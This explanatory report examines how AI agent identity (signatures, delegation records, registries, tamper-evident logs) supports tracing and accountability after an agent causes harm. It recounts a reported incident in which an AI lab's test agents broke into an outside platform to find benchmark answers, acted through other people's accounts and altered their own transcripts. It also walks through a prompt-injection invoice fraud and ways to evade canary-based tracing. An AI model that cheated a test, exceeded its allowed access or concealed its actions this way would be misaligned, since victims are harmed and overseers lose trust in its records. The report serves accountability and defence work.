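# What AI Agent Identity Can and Cannot Do for Accountability After Harm

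## What agent identity is, and what accountability after harm requires

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for someone, such as by sending messages, booking travel or paying bills. Agent identity is the set of technical arrangements that let an outsider tell one agent from another and find the person or firm behind it. In its fuller forms, the agent has an identifier, signs what it sends with a cryptographic key, and leaves records that can be traced to whoever runs it.

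Companies began deploying agents in much larger numbers in 2025, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for managing agents is "traceable identity", the ability to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authority. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US federal standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can plausibly deny those actions later.

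The obvious use of agent identity is to help someone who has lost money find out whom to ask for it. Accountability means that someone has to explain the harm, answer for it in law, and repair it. However, confirming that an agent is genuine does not rule out that it paid a thief.

### The agent and the people around it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and traditional software. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent acts directly on the world, for instance by using a flight-booking site. It can also start from a loose instruction ("pay this month's invoices") and work out the steps, which traditional software needs spelled out.

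It does this in a loop. The agent program passes the task to the model, which picks a next step. The program carries out that step with a tool, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment interface, and returns the result to the model, which picks the next one. Much of the text in this loop comes from outside sources, such as emails, web pages and PDF invoices. Many copies of an agent can run at once, so Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for the model and its supporting software as set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same product can belong to different people and behave quite differently.

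For example, a small bookkeeping firm might use an agent to pay its clients' bills. The firm is the operator, which means it deploys the agent, sets its task and decides its permissions. It almost certainly didn't train the model, so it relies on a model vendor, a company that hosts the model and keeps account records of the agent's calls to it. An attacker is an outsider who misleads or takes over someone else's agent. If a payment is misdirected, the victim is primarily the client, whose money it is. In other cases the victim could be a stranger who has never heard of the operator.

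Real deployments tend to have more parties than this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives separate identity duties to the model's developer, the agent's developer, the deployer (here, the bookkeeping firm) and the cloud platform everything runs on. A payment also needs a bank, which must decide whether to act on the order.

### The parts of an identity, in one payment

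Suppose the firm's agent is about to pay an ordinary invoice, $6,200 to the client's paper supplier.

Every order carries the agent's identifier, a unique string such as "agent-0417". *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, compares this identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which is useful because people can look up the incident and maintenance history filed under it. The paper uses "agent ID" to mean the identifier together with this kind of information about the agent, either included in the ID or linked to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each instance its own ID, because investigators could not separate the actions of otherwise identical copies if the ID only identified the type of agent.

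Anyone can copy a label, so the firm also gives the agent a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The agent keeps the secret key, and the public key goes to anyone who needs to check the agent's messages. To sign a payment order, the agent's software runs the secret key and the exact text of the order through a signing algorithm and attaches the resulting signature. The bank then runs the order, the signature and the public key through a checking algorithm. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the amount on the way. If it passes, someone with the secret key signed exactly this order, but the check doesn't show who. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs all its outgoing web requests so that sites can tell it from an impersonator.

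To know whether agent-0417 may spend the client's money, the bank still needs a delegation record, a signed statement of who authorised the agent, for what, and until when. In one design, described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the agent's human owner issues a digital credential that names the agent as its subject and lists its permissions and the period they cover. The credential expires when that period ends, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. The paper separates delegation from ownership, which binds the agent to the human responsible for it and doesn't end with any one task. The bookkeeping firm's delegation record allows the agent to pay this client's invoices of up to $50,000 until a set date.

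The payments industry has its own version, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which is now looked after by the FIDO Alliance, a sign-in standards body. The protocol uses "mandates", which the Alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes as signed credentials that record what a user has authorised an agent to do. An update released when Google handed over the protocol also covers purchases made with no human present, on instructions the user gave in advance. The bookkeeping agent works in much the same way, since a person approved a class of payments and nobody approves each one.

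A registry is a directory that links agent IDs to operators and their details. Chan and colleagues compare this to licence plates, which let the authorities trace a car to its driver. They call the underlying process identity binding, which means authenticating somebody's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. A registry could keep the operator's name private until, say, a court case requires it. For the $6,200 payment, the entry for agent-0417 would give the bookkeeping firm's legal name, its contact details and the agent's public key.

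*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that when agents hand work to one another, each log entry should record the calling agent's identity, a description of the task, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome. Such an entry can show that agent-0417 paid a paper supplier on a Tuesday, but not what the agent had read beforehand. The Singapore document therefore calls for much more detailed logs, with inputs, the details of each tool call, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including how retrieved documents influenced its decisions.

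A log is also only as good as its protection against later editing. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade that protection on four levels:

- none, where anybody with access can change an entry and leave no trace;
- append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries, though nothing cryptographic ties them together;
- hash-chained, where each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the links after it;
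- signed, where an outsider can check the record without trusting the system that produced it.

A tamper-evident log usually means one at the hash-chained or signed level. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection of this kind.

The complete kit is closer to a design target than to common practice. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let agents borrow the credentials of human staff. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to a service to get access. If five agents share one key, a payment record shows only that one of the five paid.

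### The $48,000 payment

The fraud happens with every part of the agent's identity in place. The bookkeeping firm's agent opens an invoice for the client, in which a fraudster has altered the bank details and hidden instructions to the agent. The agent follows the instructions and orders a payment of $48,000 of the client's money to the fraudster's account. The amount is under the $50,000 limit and the delegation record is still in force. The agent signs the order with its own key, the order passes the bank's check, and the bank sends the money.

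In this technique, called prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent treats them as if they came from its operator. A human clerk who found a note inside an invoice telling clerks which account to use would probably question who wrote it. The attack works on an agent because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

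The case is invented, but it is close to real events. Arzu Abbasova works through nearly the same story, with a very small business and invoices under £1,000, in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary that the British security think tank RUSI published in December 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a real campaign from October 2026, in which fraudsters sent finance staff fake invoices for around $88,000, along with a message, invisible to human readers, for any AI agent handling the inbox.

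Evidence on how often a current agent would fall for a doctored invoice is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that prompt injection had been getting somewhat harder, though attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a small test of two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model, each running a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained an injection. Both models ignored a spoofed invoice with a false payment address, which is nearly the same as the bookkeeping case, but both proposed sending money to a fake transfer service they had found in documentation. The researchers had told the agents that they were on a test system, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work, and one invoice tried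 once on each of two models can't establish a rate. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers a study by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. So a capable agent will often detect a doctored invoice, but a firm that pays thousands of invoices a year should expect its agent to miss one eventually.

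In a variant of the case, a thief breaks into the machine that runs the firm's agent and copies the secret key. From another computer, the thief sends the bank the same order to pay $48,000 to the same account, with the same identifier, the same delegation record and a valid signature. The agent is not involved, so it reads no invoice, makes no decision and makes no call to the model vendor. The bank could not tell from the order alone whether the thief or the misled agent had sent it.

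### Four situations that look alike from outside

The money can reach the wrong account in two ways besides the invoice and the copied key, and neither involves an outside attacker.

| Situation | How the $48,000 goes astray | Who signs the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agent errs by itself | It mixes up the bank details of two payees | The agent |
| The agent is misled | It follows instructions hidden in an invoice | The agent |
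| The agent is compromised | A thief uses a copy of its key | The thief |
| The operator is malicious | The firm has it pay an accomplice | The agent, on the firm's orders |

In every row, the bank receives a correctly signed order, within the limit, from a registered agent. The rows differ in the invoice file, the agent's log, the vendor's account records, the security of the machine that held the key, and the instructions the firm's staff typed in. Chan and colleagues recognized much of this in 2024, when they gave user instructions, hijacking and malfunction as reasons why two instances of one system might behave differently.

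Two press reports from 2026, both cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), describe real cases, one of an agent making an error and one of an agent being misled. Cointelegraph reported that an agent called Lobstar Wilde had accidentally sent $442,000 to a beggar. CryptoSlate reported that somebody had used a tweet to exploit the crypto wallet of the chatbot Grok without compromising a private key. Guarding the key better would not have prevented the Grok exploit.

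The categories in the table can overlap. Compromise includes more than key theft. An attacker who controls the agent's software or its host machine can leave the agent running and make it sign anything, so the order really does come from the agent. An attacker might also use a hidden instruction to trick the agent into giving away its credentials, then use them later. And a dishonest operator has an incentive to plant a doctored invoice in its own inbox and claim to have been fooled.

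### The questions inside accountability

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often confuse. They define accountability, the goal, as an auditor being able to determine whether a system followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing is the process of examining that evidence. They hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which seems right, but their goal doesn't extend to compensation, such as returning the $48,000 to the client in the bookkeeping case.

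For the client, then, accountability comes apart into six questions:

1. Who acted? Somebody has to link the payment to the agent and the agent to its operator, which is what attribution means. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, divides this more finely, into who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with what tool and on whose authority. It also requires the record to distinguish the agent from the user it acts for. Here the chain runs from the client, through the firm, to the agent and the bank's payment interface.
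2. Why did the agent, or whoever held its key, send the money there? Answering this means working out which of the four situations occurred, and the payment order is no help.
3. Who has to answer for it in law? Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give the name "thin" identity to the tying of every AI action to some human principal. They call finding that person a necessary first step in the cases where a human should be liable, and they leave open whether the law will hold anyone liable in a given case. A bookkeeping firm that fell for a fraud is easy to name. Whether it owes its client $48,000 is a separate matter.
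4. Can anyone prove it? The firm holds the agent's log, and the firm is also the party the client would be suing.
5. Does the client get the money back? A proven claim is worth little against a fraudster nobody can find, or against a firm that cannot pay.
6. Does any of this make the next such payment less likely? Chan and colleagues expect attribution to discourage misuse, and a malicious operator who has to sign every order under a registered name does have something to fear. The fraudster who doctored the invoice signed nothing, and the registry has no entry for him.

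## Tracing a harmful act to the operator

Finding the operator behind the misdirected $48,000 takes one lookup. The client complains to the bank, the bank finds "agent-0417" in the payment order, and the registry links that ID to the bookkeeping firm. The lookup is quick because the firm had already registered its agent, the agent had put its ID on the order, and the bank had kept a copy.

Some people want this kind of lookup to work for agents everywhere. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agent Name Service project on 10 November 2026. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, compares it to the internet's Domain Name System, which lets people check who is behind a website when combined with security certificates. Lopez concedes that the domain system does this imperfectly.

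If the agent presented no ID, or nobody kept it, investigators have to search other people's records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends a company's servers millions of queries an hour. The company can see the queries, when they arrived and which network addresses they came from, but not the model calls behind them. The model vendor's logs link every call to a customer account but don't show what the agent then did to anybody else. With enough time, investigators can usually connect the two sets of records by combining platform records, network logs, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they worry about volume because every incident needs its own investigation across several companies.

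### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The earliest action the company later recovered dates from 9 July. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know who was responsible or which model the agents ran on, including whether it was hosted by a vendor or was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

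By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it had analysed with AI in hours instead of the usual days, but the log had not revealed whose agents were involved. A fuller reconstruction of the agents' actions followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Investigators had recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and they matched these against Hugging Face's platform logs. Much of the material was encrypted, and they used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of it.

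The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. OpenAI had been running them in an internal test of hacking ability, and they had gone looking for the test's answers. Neither company knew this yet when, according to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk that OpenAI gave.

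On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Nothing connected the activity with Hugging Face at the time. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an internal OpenAI server. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

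The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days passed between the victim's disclosure and the announcement that OpenAI's models were responsible. That is fast for a hacking case, but it took a good deal of luck. OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, so it held all the records that would normally be split between two companies. It still didn't make the connection until a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. The alert that started its search came from activity against OpenAI's own systems, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not targeted those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look. Hugging Face had the hostname, but it could help trace the operator only if someone recognised it.

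OpenAI also chose to come forward. Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Tracing it would probably have been harder too, because the match on 20 July depended on two companies sharing information freely within hours.

An ID lookup would not have helped much. OpenAI had never meant these agents to reach outsiders, so it had no reason to give them an ID that outsiders could read. They also acted partly through other people's accounts, so an investigator who trusted the names on those accounts would have identified bystanders. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 700 agents took part and that they had also found ways to alter their own transcripts. But once OpenAI had named itself, the number of agents hardly mattered, because one operator's name covered all of them. That name was enough for California to know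 whom to sue in November.

### The system labelled CyberGym

The outside machine that the agents used as a base, which ran on the cloud platform Modal, raised a separate tracing problem because it was named CyberGym. CyberGym is also a hacking benchmark built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who built ExploitGym, the newer benchmark that OpenAI's agents were trying to beat. On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the agents had reached infrastructure "tied to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark". A reader could easily have concluded that the Berkeley researchers had left their own system open.

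Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up the system and labelled it CyberGym, and the system offered outsiders a way in that the real CyberGym does not have. The maintainers of ExploitGym had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers, said in an interview carried by The Star (*Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*, 2026) that many copies of CyberGym exist and that he didn't know who had set up this one.

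Modal described the system as a customer's own application but did not name the customer. Modal presumably knows which account paid for the machine, and that account is a much better lead than the label, which anyone could have typed.

### Asking the vendor who read a marked message

The two companies found each other because both happened to hold the same stolen credentials. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match on purpose for agents that call a model hosted by a vendor. Their method is to place a recognisable marker, which they call a canary, where the agent can read it, and then ask the vendor which account's agent did.

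Take an agent with a faulty stopping rule that keeps emailing a stranger. The tracing would go like this:

1. The stranger reports the emails to an authority, which could be the police or a platform's abuse team, so long as the vendor accepts requests from it. The authority replies to the agent in the stranger's place and includes a unique reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
2. The authority notes when the agent took in the reply and adds a margin on each side for queues and badly set clocks. It sends the code and this time window to every vendor that takes part.
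3. Each vendor searches the text that went into its models during the window, across all the sessions active at the time. (A session is one run of an agent, such as a single conversation.) The authority doesn't get to see unrelated customers' data.
4. The vendor draws up a ranked list of matching sessions, each tied to an account. It can then warn or suspend an account holder itself, or pass the matches to the authority for investigation.

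The operator doesn't have to cooperate or have registered anything, but the agent has to read the marker. If nobody can write to the agent directly, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant the marker there, along with a trigger that records when the agent reads it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never sees the marker and the search finds nothing.

This makes the method better suited to an agent that is still causing trouble than to a single finished act like the $48,000 payment. It may still work for a finished act, because Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage as a marker if it is unique within the window. An investigator with a copy of something the agent had read, such as the doctored invoice, could ask the vendor to search its logs for that text, if the logs went back far enough.

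A malicious operator can defeat a reference code by running every incoming message through a program that rewords it. For this case, the authority marks the content with properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's emotional state or the way a web page organises its material. Angry callers are common, so one property is not enough to identify anyone. The authority therefore picks several at random from a long list and includes them all in what the agent will read. The vendor uses a classifier to count how many of the chosen properties appear in each session, and reports the sessions that reach a threshold. The authority keeps its selection secret, so an operator who knew the whole list and the threshold would still not know which properties to remove.

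### How well the search works

Chocron and colleagues tested this in three settings. They generated 200,000 synthetic chats of twelve turns each, used real web pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), and built a hacking agent, which they gave fifteen security puzzles.

Reference codes worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. The vendor's search recovered every code the researchers placed in a conversation or a puzzle server's response. Codes on web pages sometimes did not reach the model, because agents often strip or summarise a page first, so a code's position on the page affects whether it gets through.

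The results for the secret sets of properties were more mixed. In the table, "found" is the share of marked sessions the search picked out, and "false" is the share of unmarked sessions it matched by mistake.

| Setting | Found, 5 properties | False, 5 properties | Found after targeted rewriting, 5 properties | Found, stricter search | False, stricter search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 79.0% | 0.20% |
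| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% | 96.9% | 1.80% |

The stricter search required at least six of nine properties to appear in conversations, at least six of seven in web pages, and all seven in hacking. Nobody was trying to evade the stricter searches in these figures, so 79% is the result against an operator who doesn't alter the text.

Targeted rewriting, in which the operator knows the full list and replaces every listed property it finds, made conversations much harder to trace but had little effect on web pages. Chocron and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since a web page shows its purpose in the menu, headings and body text, while a short chat may show a property only once. However, in a separate test with nine properties in each conversation, rewriting roughly doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of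 their names and numbers, which a scammer probably needs. An operator could instead discard every conversation that contained six or more of the listed properties. This would defeat the stricter search, but it would also remove 84% of ordinary conversations.

The false-match rate for conversations is more reliable than the rate for hacking because it is based on 180,000 unmarked chats, although these were synthetic. The hacking rate is based on only 150 sessions, so a single false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked examples in the web and hacking tests were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

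### A hundred false matches

Even a false-match rate of 0.2% can produce many wrong matches, because the vendor checks every session in the window. Suppose the vendor has 50,000 active sessions (an invented figure) and exactly one belongs to the agent. The stricter search has a 79% chance of listing the right session, but it will also list about 50,000 × 0.002 = 100 wrong ones. A session picked at random from the list therefore has less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

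The ranking should help, since the marked session will tend to score higher than the others, although an investigator can't work out from the two rates how often it will rank first. Chocron and colleagues present the list as something for an abuse team to review. A team could manage to review a hundred sessions, but suspending a hundred accounts on this evidence would be indefensible. The number of false matches also grows with each vendor the authority asks. Five vendors of this size would produce about 500, and at four of the five every match would be false.

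The authority can reduce false matches by searching again. It marks a later message with a new random draw of nine properties and keeps only the sessions that match both times. If the two searches are independent, about 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 false matches remain on average, and the right session remains with probability 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%. A session that matches both times is then the right one about three times in four. With a third search, the authority could accept any session that matched at least twice, which would raise the chance of keeping the right one to about 89% but also raise the average number of false matches to about 0.6.

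All of this depends on independence, which means that a wrong session that matched once is no more likely than any other wrong session to match again. There are good reasons to doubt it. Chocron and colleagues point out that knowing how common each property is doesn't settle how often properties occur together, and they make no general claim about this. Some conversations are simply richer than others. A long, emotional, wandering chat will contain many of the thirty listed properties, whichever nine the authority happens to draw. If a conversation contains *c* of the thirty, its chance of matching at least six of a random nine is

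$$P(c)=\sum_{j=6}^{9}\frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{30-c}{9-j}}{\binom{30}{9}}$$

This is about 0.09% for a conversation with seven of the properties and about 6.2%, or seventy times as high, for one with twelve.

If 1,000 of the 50,000 conversations contained twelve of the properties and the rest contained seven, a single search would produce about 105 false matches. This mix is invented, but the result is close to the measured rate. About 62 of the false matches would come from the 1,000 conversations with twelve properties. Each of those 62 would have a 6.2% chance of matching again in the second search, so about four false matches would pass both searches instead of 0.2. A session that passed both would then be the right one only about one time in seven.

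The problem is worse if investigators compare accounts instead of sessions, which they would have to do if the agent had started a new session between the two searches. A large customer-service company might be running 2,000 of the 50,000 conversations. It would average four false matches per search, so it would have about a 98% chance of appearing on any one list and would nearly always appear on both. A small operator with one agent would hardly ever appear on both by accident, so a repeated match is much weaker evidence against a large account than against a small one.

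Waiting between searches would help somewhat, because many of the wrong sessions would have ended. A different kind of second check would be better. If the operator isn't rewording its input, a reference code in the next message would eliminate nearly all the false matches. Otherwise, the authority could use records that don't depend on the vendor's classifier, such as those of a phone company or a bank. The match between OpenAI and Hugging Face was convincing partly because it didn't depend on such a classifier. It rested on replaced credentials, a hostname and a storage account, and two companies are unlikely to share all three by coincidence.

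### Where the trail ends

Even a correct match leads only to a vendor account. If the account belongs to a software company that runs agents for hundreds of customers, someone still has to search the company's records to find the right customer. If a criminal opened the account under a false name or used a stolen API key, the account holder may be fictitious or another victim.

The vendor search cannot find agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no vendor has a record of the calls. Hugging Face used this setup for its own investigation. The commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, partly to keep that data in-house. An attacker can keep its model calls private in the same way. An agent that uses an open-weight model may still be traceable, though, because many operators rent access from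 a hosting company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, which has the account records.

If an unregistered agent runs on its operator's own model, neither the ID lookup nor the vendor search will identify the operator. Investigators must then use the evidence they would use to trace a human hacker, such as network addresses, server rentals and payments. Chocron and colleagues note that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they act through many of the same accounts and networks.

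The hardest case would be an agent with no owner. Lopez imagines one called Lucy, which starts on somebody's laptop or in a laboratory, moves its money to a wallet that only it controls, and copies itself to a rented server. He acknowledges that nobody has yet documented such a system, but argues that no current technology would prevent one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not ownerless, because although they acted without OpenAI's knowledge, OpenAI had launched them and was running their models throughout.

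Lucy would also leave a trail, despite being called "ownerless." Somebody started the original program, and a server company rents out the machine and takes the payments. If Lucy used a hosted model, the vendor would have an account for it. Investigators might follow these leads and still find no living person or company that controlled the agent when it did the harm, but they would at least have found the server company, which could switch the machine off.

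## Checking what a valid agent signature proves

Suppose the registry has led the client to the bookkeeping firm, and the firm doubts that its agent sent the $48,000 order. The bank has kept the order, so it can rerun the checks it made at the time and add any it skipped. The five possible checks cover the signature, the certificate behind the public key, revocation, the delegation record, and attestation of the agent's software and machine.

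### What each check rules out

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the order since it was signed, and that it didn't come from a fraudster who knows the agent's ID but has no key. However, someone who intercepted a genuine order last month could send it again with its original signature, so the signed text needs something that makes each order unique. In *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, every signed record contains a timestamp and a fingerprint of the agent's previous record. A copied record would have an old timestamp, and its fingerprint wouldn't match the agent's latest record.

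The bank also needs the right public key. Anyone can generate a key pair in a second and announce that the public half belongs to agent-0417. To prevent this, an issuer signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular agent. The issuer may itself have a certificate from a higher issuer, and the bank follows the signatures up to an issuer it already trusts. In Hood's scheme, the agent's ID is a fingerprint of its founding document, which names the owner and is signed by the platform that issued it, so nobody can substitute another owner without changing the ID. All this depends on how carefully the issuer checked who was applying. If it accepted forged company papers, the certificate would be technically valid even though the firm did not exist.

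Revoking a certificate may not expose orders that a thief signed before the revocation. When a firm discovers that a thief has its key, it asks the issuer to revoke the certificate, and orders signed with that key fail from then on. For a past payment, the bank has to check whether the certificate was in force when the order arrived. Suppose the thief copied the key on Monday and ordered the payment on Tuesday, and the firm noticed on Friday. Hood's rule is to suspect records made after the revocation and to treat earlier ones as valid, on the grounds that the agent was in good standing when it made them. This rule would accept Tuesday's order, even though the agent didn't make it. Hood accepts that the chain of records offers no protection once an attacker has the signing key.

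It would help to record when the theft probably happened as well as when the firm reported it, and revocation lists for web certificates have an optional field for this. But a firm that regretted a payment could then claim that a thief had taken its key the day before. The bank should also use the time it received the order, since a thief with the key can write any time into the order itself.

The bank uses the delegation record to check separately whether agent-0417 may make this payment. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether it is authorized. The bank compares the order with the client, payment type, limit and end date in the record. It would refuse a payment of $52,000 or one sent a day after the record expired, but the $48,000 order passes. A second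 order for the same amount would also pass, because the record limits each invoice but sets no monthly total. The record also lets the agent choose the payee.

Attestation checks which program was running. A secure chip in the firm's machine computes a fingerprint of the agent program as it loads. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint and a random number from the bank, so that nobody can reuse an old report. If the fingerprint matches the approved program, the bank can rule out an altered copy. If the report also covers the agent's signing key, the bank can rule out that the signature was made on another computer. An attacker could still take over the program after it loads.

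The report usually doesn't cover the model either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* notes that SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying software in the cloud, attests which machine or container is running, not which model. The bookkeeping firm's model runs on the vendor's computers, where neither the firm nor the bank can measure it. The paper proposes adding a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with its declared performance. This might catch an operator who secretly swapped in another model. But an agent that has read a doctored invoice is still running the right model, and one bad payment among thousands would barely change its average performance.

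### Why the signature cannot reveal a misled agent

Let *M* mean that hidden instructions misled the agent, *H* that it acted as the firm intended, and *V* that the signature is valid. The checking algorithm has three inputs: the order, the signature and the public key. The invoice is not among them. Whatever the agent has read, its software signs the resulting order in the same way with the same key, so *V* is equally probable under *M* and *H*. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds, then reads

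$$\frac{P(M\mid V)}{P(H\mid V)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(V\mid M)}{P(V\mid H)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\times 1$$

The last fraction before the second equals sign is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If one order in a thousand comes from a misled agent, the odds that a given order does are 1 to 999 both before and after the signature check. A longer key or a better algorithm doesn't change this, because a valid signature is still equally probable under both explanations.

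The contents of the order can change the probability that the agent was misled. Suppose that 95% of orders from misled agents go to an account the client has never paid before, compared with 2% of other orders (both figures are invented). Payment to a new account then has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, which raises the probability that the agent was misled from 0.1% to about 4.5%. The bank could draw the same inference from an unsigned order, because the signature only assures it that nobody changed the account number in transit.

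### When the key is stolen

A copied key produces equally valid signatures, so the likelihood ratio between theft and normal operation is also 1. The signature does rule out outsiders without the key, which matters to a victim who already knows the money was misdirected. The table breaks down 100 misdirected payments, again with invented figures.

| Explanation | Before any check | After a valid signature | If nobody could copy the key |
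|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without the key | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Misled agent | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Thief with a copied key | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent's own error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious operator | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A valid signature raises the probability of a misled agent from 30% to 60%, only because it rules out outsiders. A misled agent is still three times as likely as a copied key.

The last column assumes a hardware-bound key. A chip generates the secret key and never releases it, so the agent's software must send the chip each order to sign. Unless the chip has a flaw, a thief can't use the key from another computer, and the misled agent's share rises to 75%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some thieves would take over the firm's machine instead and have the chip sign there. The chip signs whatever the machine sends it, so for this kind of attack the ratio returns to 1.

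Attestation can help determine whether a machine was hijacked. Suppose the genuine program passes attestation 98% of the time and one altered by an attacker passes 2% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, for altered versus genuine software. If altered software was a third as likely as a misled agent before the check, it is 1/147 as likely after a pass. But a pass doesn't help distinguish a misled agent from one working properly, because both run the approved program.

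In the two versions of the bookkeeping case, the five checks come out like this:

| Check | The invoice misleads the agent | A thief uses a copied key elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Pass | Pass |
| Certificate chain | Pass | Pass |
| Revocation when the order arrived | Pass | Pass, unless the firm had already reported the theft |
| Delegation record | Pass | Pass |
| Attestation | Pass | Fail, if the bank requires a fresh report covering the key |

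So a bank that insisted on all five would stop the thief and still pay the fraudster who doctored the invoice.

### How often hidden instructions work

A signature doesn't change the odds that an agent was hijacked by prompt injection, so it matters how often such attacks succeed. Success rates have fallen a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own agent safety tests of Opus 5 also showed the largest gains in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card*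 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

Indirect injection, the kind used in the doctored invoice, is harder to stop than an attack in the user's own message. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in an earlier model.

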